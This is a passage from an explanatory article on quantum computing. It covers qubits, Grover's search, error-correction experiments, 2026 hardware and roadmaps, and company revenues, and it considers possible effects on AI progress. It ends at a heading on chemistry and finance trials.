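# Quantum computing and its possible effects on AI capabilities and on the predictability of societal outcomes

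## How quantum computers work and what AI progress depends on

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum states, such as those of single atoms, photons or superconducting circuits. An ordinary, or *classical*, computer uses bits. The physicist Richard Feynman observed in the early 1980s that a quantum machine could easily solve some problems that are very hard for classical ones. Two algorithms from the 1990s made the idea famous. Peter Shor's factors large numbers, which threatens much of today's encryption, and Lov Grover's searches an unsorted list. The known quantum methods need far fewer steps than the best known classical ones for a few problems, but most experts expect them to help modestly at best with many others. Researchers disagree about which group the computations behind artificial intelligence (AI) belong to.

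### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

A bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit*, the basic unit of a quantum computer, also has the states 0 and 1, but each state has a number attached, called its *amplitude*. Amplitudes are complex numbers and can be negative. A state with more than one nonzero amplitude is a *superposition*. *Measuring* a qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. For example, a qubit with amplitudes 0.6 for 0 and −0.8 for 1 has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1. Measurement also destroys the original amplitudes and leaves the qubit in the state that was measured.

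Several qubits share a single list of amplitudes, with one entry for every string of 0s and 1s. Two qubits have four entries and n qubits have 2^n, so 50 qubits have about a quadrillion. In most such states the qubits are *entangled*, which means that separate descriptions of each qubit are not enough to reconstruct the whole list. For example, if two qubits have amplitude 0.707 on the string 00 and 0.707 on 11, each is equally likely to read 0 or 1, but the two always agree, however far apart they are. This agreement cannot be used to send messages faster than light. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The vast world of quantum advantage*, point out that a pair of socks with fixed colours could mimic it as long as the observers make only one kind of measurement. Classical objects cannot match the qubits' results once the observers can choose between several kinds.

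A quantum computer can easily prepare an equal superposition of all candidate answers, but measuring it returns one candidate at random, and anyone can pick a random candidate without a quantum computer. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made this point in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* to correct popular accounts, which often conclude that a quantum computer "tries all answers at once". The long list of amplitudes also can't serve as a large hard disk, because a theorem called Holevo's bound limits what anyone can reliably read out of n qubits to about n classical bits.

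Quantum algorithms rely on *interference*. Since amplitudes have signs, contributions that reach the same outcome by different paths can add up or cancel. The designer of an algorithm has to arrange the operations so that contributions to each wrong answer cancel and those to the right answer reinforce one another, without knowing which answer is right. Mathematically, quantum computing differs only slightly from ordinary randomised computing. According to *Why now is the right time to study quantum computing* (2015), the main changes are that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, may be negative or complex and that their squares, rather than the amplitudes themselves, sum to one.

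### Grover's search, worked on four items

Suppose a function f returns 1 for one item in a list and 0 for all others, and the only way to find that marked item is to evaluate f. Each evaluation is a *query*. With four items a classical search may need three queries. In an introduction to his own algorithm, Grover, in *Searching with Quantum Computers*, follows the amplitudes through the case where the third item is the marked one:

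| Step | First item | Second item | Third item (marked) | Fourth item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare an equal superposition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Query f and flip the sign of the marked item | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Mix the amplitudes | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4. Flip the sign of the first item | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5. Mix again | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

After step 2 every item still has a probability of 25%, because the query has changed only a sign, so a measurement at that point would be worthless. The mixing operation then sends each item to all four items with amplitude 0.5 or −0.5, in a fixed pattern of signs, and the new amplitude of an item is the sum over the four paths to it. In step 5 the paths into the first item contribute −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which cancel. The four paths into the third item contribute −0.25 each, which adds up to −1. The square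 of −1 is 1, so a measurement now gives the third item with certainty, after a single query.

Together, steps 3 to 5 reflect every amplitude about the average, apart from an overall sign that has no effect on probabilities. After step 2, the average is 0.25. The unmarked items' amplitudes are 0.25 above the average, so they drop to 0. The marked item's amplitude is 0.75 below it, so it rises to 1.

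On a longer list the algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5. Each item starts with amplitude 1/√N, where N is the length of the list. Each early round raises the marked item's amplitude by an amount of the same order, so about √N rounds bring it close to 1. In a classical random search, each try adds 1/N to the probability of success, so the search needs about N tries. *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (Boyer, Brassard and colleagues, 1996) shows that after j rounds the marked item has amplitude sin((2j+1)θ), where θ is the angle with sin²θ = 1/N. For four items θ is 30 degrees, and one round gives sin 90° = 1. For large N the amplitude peaks after roughly (π/4)√N rounds. A list of 2^20 items, about a million, takes 804 rounds, whereas a classical search has to check more than half the list to have better than an even chance of finding the item.

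After the peak, the amplitude falls again, so a user who runs twice as many rounds as necessary has almost no chance of success. If the million-item list contained four marked items instead of one, the same 804 rounds would succeed less than once in a million attempts. Boyer and colleagues give a variant for an unknown number of marked items. They also proved that no quantum method can find a single item with much less than half as many look-ups as Grover's. A square-root saving is therefore about the most a quantum computer can achieve on a list without any order or pattern.

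### Kinds of quantum advantage

A *quantum advantage* means that a quantum computer does a defined task better than any known classical method, in time, memory or number of samples. An advantage in time depends on how the number of steps grows with the problem's size, n. Grover's algorithm gives a *quadratic* speedup, because it needs the square root of the classical number of steps. An *exponential* speedup replaces a number of steps that grows like 2^n with one that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n^2. For n = 50, 2^n is about a quadrillion steps. A quadratic speedup reduces that to about 34 million, and an exponential speedup to n^2 reduces it to 2,500.

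On small problems, the quantum computer is slower and more expensive in either case, because each of its operations is far slower and more expensive than a classical one. This overhead matters most for quadratic speedups, and most speedups that fall short of exponential are quadratic or smaller. In *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, Aaronson (2022) doubted that these would beat classical computers in practice for a very long time, if ever. Exponential speedups have better prospects but are rare. Aaronson's list consists mainly of factoring and related problems in number theory and group theory, together with the simulation of quantum physics and chemistry. For a problem to make the list, someone must find a pattern of interference that concentrates amplitude on the unknown right answer, and there must be no fast classical method. Factoring meets the first requirement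 because it reduces to finding the period of a repeating sequence, and interference can reveal that period.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) made part of this intuition exact. Turturean used an unreleased Anthropic model to settle a question that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits with T queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. Turturean proved that any such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit with a sizeable influence on its value. A classical program can query that bit, fix its value in the polynomial, and repeat with the next influential bit. After at most (4T)^8 ε^−14 δ^−8 queries, it comes within ε of the quantum algorithm's probability on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

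These exponents make the bound impractical to use, because ten quantum queries translate into more than six trillion classical ones even before ε and δ are included. But the bound excludes exponential savings in queries on typical, patternless inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, remarked that most specialists had never believed in such speedups. The bound covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, note that the corresponding statement for search problems is false, because Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had already found a search problem on a random function with an exponential quantum speedup.

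Problems about quantum mechanics already have the kind of structure that quantum speedups need. In the panel discussion *Future of Quantum Computing* (2025), Aaronson expected big speedups for fairly generic simulations of quantum systems, but thought that purely classical problems would have to be much more specialised to benefit. Harrow, another panellist, suggested more hopefully that the apparent need for structure may partly reflect what researchers are able to prove. Whether classical problems need such structure matters for AI because text, images and program code are classical data.

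Quantum computers can sometimes save memory without saving time. A list of 2^n numbers can be encoded in the amplitudes of n qubits. Holevo's bound rules out reading the list back, but some questions about it can still be answered. Huang and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two perpendicular subspaces contains the encoded vector. Sending n qubits is enough for this, while a classical message would need on the order of 2^n bits. The encoding has no advantage for estimating the overlap of two such vectors, because a classical sampling method does equally well. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves a memory saving for standard data-analysis tasks such as classification. The quantum machine's size grows only as a power of log N, where N is the size of the problem, while a classical machine with memory below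 about N^0.99 cannot do the task from the same data. The quantum machine still has to take in about N samples one after another, so it does not save time.

Learning from fewer samples matters when data are hard to collect. When a scientist studies a quantum system with classical equipment, each experiment ends in a measurement that destroys the system's state. A quantum computer with a quantum memory could store the states from several experiments and process them together, which for some tasks reduces the number of experiments exponentially. Proofs that quantum computers need fewer samples, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, assume only quantum mechanics. Claims that quantum computers are exponentially faster also assume that classical computers have no fast method for the same problems, which is widely believed but unproven.

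### Noise and error correction

A quantum computation works only if the amplitudes survive until it ends. In real devices, stray fields and warm surroundings disturb the qubits and in effect measure them too early, a process called *decoherence*. *Quantum error correction* counters this by spreading one *logical qubit* over dozens or even thousands of *physical qubits*, the hardware devices themselves. Repeated checks on groups of physical qubits reveal where an error occurred without revealing the stored amplitudes, and the control system then undoes the error. According to the *threshold theorem*, this works for computations of any length, with a reasonable number of extra operations, provided that the error rate per operation stays below a certain value. Above that value, the added hardware introduces errors faster than the checks remove them. A machine that stays below it, and can therefore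 run long computations, is *fault-tolerant*. Nearly every algorithm with a proven speedup and a practical use needs such a machine, so when these algorithms become usable depends on the error rates and qubit counts of actual devices.

### What AI progress depends on

Modern AI systems are neural networks. A network is a long chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a large table of adjustable *weights* and applies a simple function to the result. Developers train the network by showing it examples, measuring its error and changing every weight slightly to reduce the error. How well the trained network performs depends on the developer's computing power, the quality of the training methods and the amount of suitable data.

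Most of the computing power goes into multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The weights of a layer form one matrix and a batch of inputs forms another. Training multiplies them to compute the layer's output, then does more matrix multiplications to work out how each weight should change. The attention mechanism, which language models use to relate the words of a text to each other, adds further matrix multiplications, and the work these take grows with the square of the text's length. In Meta's Llama 3 405B, a language model from 2024, the lists of numbers passed between layers have more than 16,000 entries. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices by the schoolbook method takes about N^3 multiplications, or about four trillion for matrices of that width, and a training run includes an enormous number of matrix multiplications.

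Mathematicians have known since the late 1960s that multiplying two N-by-N matrices can take fewer than N^3 operations. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported OpenAI's proof that the true exponent is exactly 9/4, so the number of operations must grow roughly as N^2.25. This rules out the exponent of 2 that many specialists had expected for exact classical multiplication. The result has little bearing on today's data centres, where the simple N^3 method remains standard because the methods that need fewer operations at large N have large overheads and use computer memory poorly.

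Better methods and more data can partly substitute for computing power. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina et al., 2025), a survey of how quantum algorithms might be used for neural networks, describes an experiment in which researchers grouped the images in a large collection by similarity and trained on a well-chosen subset. Performance improved much faster with each added image than it does with unselected data. Such selection becomes more important as language model developers run short of usable text on the web. Training sets had reached about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) by 2025, and developers increasingly use synthetic data and data that AI systems gather through their own actions.

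### Routes from quantum hardware to AI

*Quantum machine learning* (Žunkovič, 2025) sorts the field, as researchers commonly do, by whether the data come from a classical or quantum source and whether a classical or quantum device processes them. Most proposals for AI would process classical data on a quantum device.

The most direct proposal is to keep the training run on classical computers and use a quantum processor to speed up one computationally demanding step. Quantum methods can approximate the product of two N-by-N matrices in roughly N^2 steps, with more steps for higher precision, and Grover's algorithm could in principle search through candidate settings for a training run. This approach would affect AI progress through computing power, but the savings are modest. A quantum matrix product takes about N times fewer steps than the schoolbook method, or some 16,000 times fewer at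 the width of Llama 3, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate that quantum hardware is about 10^13 times slower for the same money.

In compact data processing, a small quantum machine would read a huge stream of samples and distil a classifier or a summary from it, using the memory savings that Zhao and colleagues proved. This could help with sorting and selecting training data. How useful it is depends on whether developers are limited by memory, since a classical machine with enough memory can do the same basic tasks.

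Another hope is that quantum computers will allow new kinds of model. A *quantum neural network* is a quantum circuit with adjustable parameters, which are trained on data much like the weights of a classical network. Such circuits would provide better methods if they captured patterns that classical networks miss or learned from fewer examples. Researchers can predict little from theory about how well they would perform at scale. Classical machine learning advanced largely by trial and error, and classical computers can simulate only small quantum networks, so the decisive experiments will require larger quantum computers.

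In the remaining route, a quantum computer would calculate how molecules and materials behave in cases that classical simulation cannot handle, and a classical neural network would learn from the results. Huang and colleagues observe that a classical model trained on such data can solve problems that classical computation cannot solve without the data. Simulation is the task for which the case for quantum speedups is strongest, and this route does not require loading text or images into the quantum computer. But the data would be about physics and chemistry, and Gundlach and colleagues see no clear reason to expect that advantages in learning from quantum experiments will carry over to generating language or recognising images.

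## Quantum hardware in 2026

On the best machines of 2026, an operation on two physical qubits fails a little less than once in a thousand tries, but useful algorithms consist of billions of operations. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, expect useful work to begin at around 100 qubits with an error rate near 10^−10, while large chemistry calculations would need more than 1,000 qubits and 10^−15. Physical qubits alone cannot reach these rates, so error correction has to lower the error rate by about seven orders of magnitude even for the first useful work. In 2026, error correction worked better than ever before on single logical qubits. But the machine with the best results is also slow, which is a serious disadvantage for most AI uses.

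### Error correction step by step

The *Steane code* stores one logical qubit in seven physical ones and is small enough to work through by hand. Wysocki, Gonzalez De Mendoza and colleagues ran it on a 20-qubit machine made by Quantinuum in *Logical Gate Set Tomography* (2026).

The machine first entangles the seven qubits, so that the logical qubit's two amplitudes belong to two joint states of all seven. It cannot make backup copies, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. But no single physical qubit holds the amplitudes, so damage to one qubit does not destroy the information. The damage can be a *bit flip*, which swaps a qubit's amplitudes for 0 and 1, or a *phase flip*, which reverses the sign of its amplitude for 1. Most disturbances are small drifts, but the check measurements turn each drift into either a complete flip or no flip.

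With the qubits numbered 1 to 7, the bit-flip checks cover three groups: 4, 5, 6 and 7; 2, 3, 6 and 7; and 1, 3, 5 and 7. For each group, the machine entangles an auxiliary qubit with the four members and measures only the auxiliary qubit. The result shows only whether the group contains an even or an odd number of 1s, so the encoded amplitudes survive. Without errors, each group contains an even number of 1s.

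A classical program, the *decoder*, then works out the most likely error. If qubit 5 has flipped, the first and third groups are odd and the second is even. Each qubit belongs to a different combination of groups, so no other single flip gives this pattern, and a small lookup table can serve as the decoder. Three more checks on the same groups find phase flips in the same way. In the experiment by Wysocki and colleagues, the control system flipped the damaged qubit back while the program was still running. Many other experiments only record the error and adjust the final result in software.

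The code fails if two qubits flip at once. If qubits 1 and 2 both flip, the second and third groups are odd, which is also the pattern for a flip of qubit 3 alone. Because one error is more likely than two, the decoder flips qubit 3, which leaves qubits 1, 2 and 3 all flipped. Every group is even again, but the logical qubit has changed from 0 to 1. The smallest number of flips that can change the logical qubit while leaving every group even is called the code's *distance*, which is three here. A code with an odd distance d can correct any (d−1)/2 errors.

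### The threshold and the price of a good logical qubit

A code of odd distance d can fail once (d+1)/2 errors coincide. If each physical operation fails with probability p, the chance of that many errors is proportional to p^((d+1)/2). Larger codes also have more parts that can fail. Together, the two effects give approximately

p_L = A × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p_L is the logical error rate per round of checks, A is a constant and p_th is the threshold. As long as p is below p_th, each increase of the distance by two divides the logical error rate by p_th/p. Researchers call this ratio the *suppression factor*.

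Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, measured it on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine. They used a family of codes whose smallest member is the Steane code. Each run prepared a logical state, went through 20 rounds of checks and then read the state out:

| Distance | Physical qubits, including those for checks | Runs | Failed runs | Logical error rate per round |
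|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10^−4 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10^−5 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10^−6 |

A suppression factor of 12 fits these results best. At that rate, going from 5 × 10^−6 to below 10^−10 would take five more steps, to distance 17, because 5 × 10^−6 / 12^5 is about 2 × 10^−11. A distance-17 logical qubit in this code family has 433 physical qubits, so 100 logical qubits would need about 43,000 physical qubits.

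Google's superconducting chip Willow, described in *Nature* in 2025, had a suppression factor of 2.14 and an error rate of 1.4 × 10^−3 at distance 7. For Willow, the same calculation gives distance 51 and roughly 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. Better physical qubits therefore greatly reduce the number needed. Both extrapolations assume that no rarer type of fault, such as one that hits many qubits at once, becomes the main source of error once the common errors are gone, and three failures are too few to test this.

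### Four types of machine

Superconducting machines use small electrical circuits on a chip, cooled almost to absolute zero. They are fast, but on Google's and IBM's chips a qubit can interact only with its neighbours, so programs need many operations to move states across the chip.

Trapped-ion machines hold charged atoms in electric fields and operate on them with lasers. In the Helios machine, barium ions travel from a storage ring through a junction into two operating regions, so any two of them can interact. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured average error of 0.079% for two-qubit operations and 0.0025% for single-qubit operations.

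Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms in focused laser beams and can move them around. Infleqtion's *Sqale, the Most Scalable Path to Commercial Quantum Computing* gives an error rate below 0.3% for two-qubit operations. Atoms sometimes escape from their traps, and the error-correction decoder has to allow for these losses.

Photonic machines use particles of light, which travel easily between chips through optical fibre but often get lost on the way. Aurora, a machine that the Canadian company Xanadu described in 2025, had 12 qubits and ran a million steps per second, but it lost far too much light for fault tolerance. PsiQuantum's design uses a joint measurement of two photons in place of an ordinary two-qubit operation, and the Californian company reported an error of about 0.8% for that measurement in the same year.

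| Type | Physical qubits | Two-qubit error | Rounds of checks per second | Operations per second, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | 105 (Willow), 156 (ibm_boston) | about 0.3% (Willow) | about 1 million | 20 million (Willow), 310,000 (ibm_boston) |
| Trapped ion | 98 (Helios) | 0.08% (Helios) | at most about 1,000 | 303 (Helios) |
| Neutral atom | over 100 (Infleqtion) | below 0.3% (Infleqtion) | at most about 1,000 | no comparable figure |
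| Photonic | 12 (Aurora, 2025) | about 0.8% (PsiQuantum, 2025) | up to 1 million by design | no comparable figure |

Superconducting machines complete each round of error checks about a thousand times faster than neutral-atom or trapped-ion machines. The decoder has to keep up with these rounds. *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026) puts its time budget at under a microsecond on superconducting machines and about a millisecond on neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) likewise gives round times of milliseconds for current neutral-atom processors. A logical operation takes at least about one round. A computation with ten billion rounds would take just under three hours at a million rounds per second and almost four months at a thousand rounds per second.

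The last column of the table comes from *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Sandia National Laboratories, Quantinuum and other institutions. The team ran random circuits of increasing size on each machine and recorded the largest it could complete with acceptably little error. They also recorded each machine's speed, adjusted for the extra runs that errors made necessary. The largest circuits had 216 operations on Willow, 204 on ibm_boston and 1,504 on Helios. Helios can therefore run a circuit about seven times as large as Willow's, but its adjusted speed is about 66,000 times slower.

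Proctor and colleagues also ran their test on Helios with up to eight logical qubits in the Steane code. The largest successful circuit fell to 40 operations and the speed to 4.9 operations per second, about 60 times slower than the same machine without encoding. The test circuits contain many rotations by arbitrary angles, which are easy on physical qubits but which an encoded machine has to build from sequences of simpler steps. The team also chose the code for its simplicity, so better designs should improve on these results. The figure of 4.9 operations per second is the closest thing to a measured speed for general, error-corrected computation on a leading machine.

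How much this speed matters depends on how quickly classical computers can solve the same problem. Some problems in chemistry have no practical classical method, so even a slow quantum computer would be useful for them. Proctor and colleagues estimate that 800 operations per second would be enough to calculate an energy level of FeMoco, the active core of an enzyme that helps bacteria make fertiliser from air, in five days. However, the circuit would have about 340 million operations in their units, roughly 200,000 times as many as Helios can run. In most AI uses, a quantum processor would have to compete with chips that each do around 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, so it would need to solve the problem in far fewer steps.

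Physical qubits are improving too slowly to be a realistic alternative to error correction. The size of circuit that can be run has doubled about every 1.4 years on Quantinuum's machines and about every 2.1 years on IBM's. Proctor and colleagues calculate that, at this pace, machines without error correction would become able to solve useful problems between 2050 and 2070. *Error mitigation*, which IBM uses in many of its experiments, estimates the error-free answer from a large number of noisy runs. In the benchmark, it raises ibm_boston's limit from 204 to 899 operations but cuts its speed from 310,000 operations per second to 91.

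### Quantinuum's results in autumn 2026

In November, Hughes (2026) reported in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* that Helios had a failure rate of 0.0005%. This is the 5 × 10^−6 that Lavasani and colleagues measured at distance 7 for one logical qubit during one round of checks. At that rate, a stored qubit has an even chance of lasting about 140,000 rounds. Because the estimate rests on only three failed runs, the true rate could easily be between 3 and 9 in a million.

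Much of the improvement came from reducing *leakage*, in which a barium ion slips out of the two energy levels that stand for 0 and 1 and into one of six others close by. A leaked ion disturbs every operation it takes part in, and the resulting errors spread. The team used laser pulses to push leaked ions back, which cut their share by a factor of 6.5 and lowered the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. The pulses took no extra time because they ran while the ions were being cooled anyway.

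The experiment also covered *Clifford gates*, a family of operations that many codes can perform with little overhead. At distance 5, random two-qubit Clifford gates had an error of 7 × 10^−5, compared with 9.5 × 10^−4 on unencoded qubits. But classical computers can efficiently simulate circuits made only of Clifford gates. To run arbitrary algorithms, a quantum computer needs at least one further operation, usually the *T gate*. In most codes, a T gate requires a specially prepared auxiliary state and a measurement. The next operation depends on the corrected measurement result, so decoding must happen while the computation is running. Lavasani and colleagues did not test T gates, and they decoded their data after the runs, although they found that several decoders, including machine-learned ones, would be fast enough.

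Quantinuum's September 2026 paper, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani et al., 2026), describes an experiment aimed at using fewer qubits. The team stored two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, not counting those used for the checks. The error rate was 4.6 × 10^−5 per logical qubit per round, with a 95% interval from about 2 × 10^−5 to 1.1 × 10^−4. The distance-5 code in the table above has a similar error rate but uses 19 physical qubits for one logical qubit. The team also tested Clifford gates on the two logical qubits and a link to a second code that could supply the states for T gates, but it did not perform T gates. In simulations with moderately better physical operations, the same code's error rate fell to between 10^−6 and 10^−8. Quantum Computing Report (2026) lists larger versions that use 60 and 100 physical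 qubits for two logical ones.

On 2 December the company announced a computation that did include the full set of operations, with the decoder running on NVIDIA graphics processors. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the program combined two codes, one of which encodes eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. At seven points the next operation depended on a measurement, so the program had 2^7 = 128 possible paths. The decoder returned its results in time at each point. In a separate test, decoding reduced the error per layer of logical operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. The lower rate is still more than a thousand times the 0.0005% for storing a qubit, which suggests that computing with logical qubits lags far behind storing them.

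### What a count of logical qubits means

Infleqtion, an American company, ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms in September 2026. The code has distance 2 (Ivezic 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*), whereas the single logical qubit on Helios has distance 7. A distance-2 code can detect a single error but cannot show which qubit caused it. If a group of four qubits should contain an even number of 1s and the count is odd, any of the four may have flipped, so the experimenters can only discard the run.

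Discarding runs works well for short programs but badly for long ones. If each step triggers a check in 1% of runs, about 37% of runs survive 100 steps, but only one in 23,000 survives 1,000 steps, and useful algorithms have billions. Discarding even a few runs can make an error rate look better. Berthusen and colleagues report an error rate of 4.6 × 10^−5, which fell to 9.3 × 10^−6 when they dropped the 0.4% of runs in which the decoder was least certain, about twice as many runs as had originally failed. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) gives its main results without discarding any runs, on the grounds that a long computation needs operations that work every time.

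Wysocki and colleagues kept 95.9% of attempts for each T gate and discarded the rest because the auxiliary state failed its test. A larger machine could prepare that state again before it interacts with the data, without restarting the main computation.

Published counts also mix stored qubits with qubits that compute. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that Google decoded its main distance-7 result after the experiment and performed no logical operations on the qubit. The 48 logical qubits of QuEra, a neutral-atom company in Boston, did run programs, but their code only detected errors. Troyer and Nayak of Microsoft and Martinis of the hardware company Qolab therefore propose reserving the term *scalable logical qubit* for one that meets four conditions:

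1. Repeated error correction preserves it throughout the computation.
2. It supports a full set of fault-tolerant operations, with decoding fast enough for later steps to depend on earlier measurements.
3. It belongs to a family of codes in which adding physical qubits predictably lowers the error rate.
4. There is a credible way to build hundreds or thousands of them without losing quality.

Helios has met the first three conditions, but in separate experiments. Lavasani and colleagues showed the falling error rates, and the December computation used the full set of operations with live decoding. Helios cannot meet the fourth condition because it has only 98 physical qubits, and one distance-7 logical qubit uses 73 of them. Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits do not meet the first condition.

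The fourth condition also has a stricter requirement that the number of physical qubits grow no faster than N × log(1/ε) for N logical qubits with error rate ε. In the codes that Google and Lavasani and colleagues used, it grows with the square of that logarithm. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes the codes with the best-documented error suppression so far and favours denser codes, which are harder to decode.

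Other groups have met some of the listed requirements. In late 2025, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a suppression factor of about 1.4 on a superconducting chip with 107 qubits. The chip's error rate is therefore below the threshold, but each step to a larger code reduces logical errors only slightly. Logical operations on superconducting chips are at an earlier stage. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) reports an error of about 4% per round for a logical qubit, even when it was only being stored.

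The largest neutral-atom experiment in the review *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026) used up to 96 logical qubits of distance 4, enough to correct one error and detect two. In the same experiment, enlarging a code to distance 5 gave a 2.14-fold improvement. A second review, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing: Principles, Routes, Progress, and Challenges* (2026), adds two results from 2026. In *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026), Atom Computing reports correcting errors over many rounds, with an error rate that fell as the code grew. QuEra's team reduced the number of physical qubits per logical qubit to about two, but only for storage.

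### Roadmaps and what companies delivered

IBM has the longest public track record. In 2020 it promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and it presented each on schedule. It then focused on making better qubits instead of adding more, so the IBM machine that Proctor and colleagues chose as one of the most advanced of 2026 has only 156. IBM now plans to build a fault-tolerant machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029.

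Quantinuum launched Helios in November 2025, on schedule (*Introducing Helios*). The company's first fully fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, is due in 2029. Google's roadmap has six technical milestones, and Google reported reaching the first in 2019 and the second in 2023. The third is a logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million, made of about 1,000 physical qubits. Helios has come within a factor of about five of that error rate using 73 physical qubits.

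Targets for logical qubits are harder to score. Infleqtion originally planned ten logical qubits with error correction for 2026. In September 2025, it announced 12 logical qubits with error *detection* and said it was ahead of schedule. Infleqtion's *Quantum Computing* now also labels the step to 30 logical qubits in 2026 "Error Detection". The company has thus exceeded its original target of ten on time, but without the error correction it first promised. In December 2024, Infleqtion gave a target of more than 100 logical qubits by 2028. It also aims for 1,000 by 2030.

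QuEra promised 100 logical qubits by 2026 in its roadmap. The neutral-atom review describes 96, but they were part of a laboratory experiment with Harvard University. A commercial machine would have to keep that many qubits corrected through long programs. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) names computations with about a million logical operations as the next goal for this type of machine. Such computations require logical gate error rates near 10^−6 and faster decoders.

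Microsoft is pursuing a different kind of qubit, whose physical design should make it resistant to errors. It presented a first chip, Majorana 1, in February 2025, but other physicists disputed the evidence that the chip contained a working qubit of this kind.

IBM and Quantinuum have a good record with machines made of physical qubits. That record is weaker evidence about whether they will have a fault-tolerant computer in 2029, because such a computer also depends on error rates staying low in much larger machines and on decoders that can serve hundreds of logical qubits at once.

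## Commercial use and disputed claims of quantum advantage

Fault-tolerant quantum computers are about three years away on most roadmaps, but companies already sell access to today's machines. Their customers in 2026 are mainly governments, research centres and large firms that want to learn what a quantum computer could do for them. No quantum computer has yet been conclusively shown to beat classical ones at a problem of practical importance. Researchers have claimed an advantage several times since 2019 on tasks chosen for their difficulty, but classical programs later matched several of these experiments, including the one IBM announced most prominently in 2026.

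### Customers and revenue

Many users send programs to a quantum computer through a cloud service and get back a list of measurement results. The Quantum Insider's *Quantinuum Revenue Jumps 279% in First Earnings Report Since IPO* (2026) reports that 180 organisations use Nexus, Quantinuum's cloud platform. In its third-quarter results, Quantinuum (2026) reported that users had submitted ten times as many jobs in the year to August as in the year before. It had also signed its largest cloud contract so far, which guarantees access for several years and covers the future Apollo machine. Oracle is adding Quantinuum's Helios machine to its own cloud, so that customers can try the machine without buying or running it.

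Quantinuum's revenue from all sources was $9.1 million that quarter, so the 180 organisations paid at most about $50,000 each on average.

Other customers want a machine on their own site. Rigetti, a Californian maker of superconducting machines, has sold one to C-DAC, an Indian government computing centre. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Rigetti Computing Q3 2026* (2026), Rigetti's full-year revenue target of $20 million depends on C-DAC accepting the system in the fourth quarter. D-Wave, a company founded in Canada, delivered a 4,400-qubit machine to Como in Italy. This machine is an *annealer*, a special-purpose device for optimisation problems such as scheduling and routing, whose qubits settle towards a low-energy state that represents a good solution. An annealer cannot run Shor's or Grover's algorithm, so its qubit count is not comparable with that of Helios or Willow.

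Heffernan (2026), in *Quantum Computing's Quarter*, collected the third-quarter figures of four specialised companies listed in the United States:

| Company | Main type of machine | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | Trapped ion | $173.8 million | +336% |
| Quantinuum | Trapped ion | $9.1 million | +233% |
| D-Wave | Annealer | $4.5 million | +21% |
| Rigetti | Superconducting | $1.4 million | −28% |

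The total is $188.8 million. Of this, $83.5 million came from a chip factory that IonQ bought in 2026, which leaves about $105 million from everything else. NVIDIA's data-centre business, which mainly sells chips for AI, took in $107.6 billion in one quarter, about a thousand times that $105 million.

The companies' revenue does not cover their costs. Quantinuum lost $118 million in the quarter, 13 times its revenue. IonQ reported a profit of $564 million, but only because of a change in the book value of its warrants, which are rights to buy its shares. Excluding this change and some other items, it lost $133.6 million. Investors cover most of the shortfall, and IonQ raised another $2 billion from them in October.

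Governments also pay for development. The US Department of Commerce has agreed to give D-Wave up to $100 million if it reaches milestones towards larger machines. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, has moved IBM, IonQ, Atom Computing and the Australian company Diraq into the third stage of its programme to examine whether their designs could be useful on an industrial scale by 2033. IBM is designing combined quantum and classical systems with NVIDIA at Fermilab and with AMD at Oak Ridge, both US government laboratories. Rising revenue is weak evidence that the machines already solve customers' problems, because much of the money pays for building and studying them.

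### Trials in chemistry and finance

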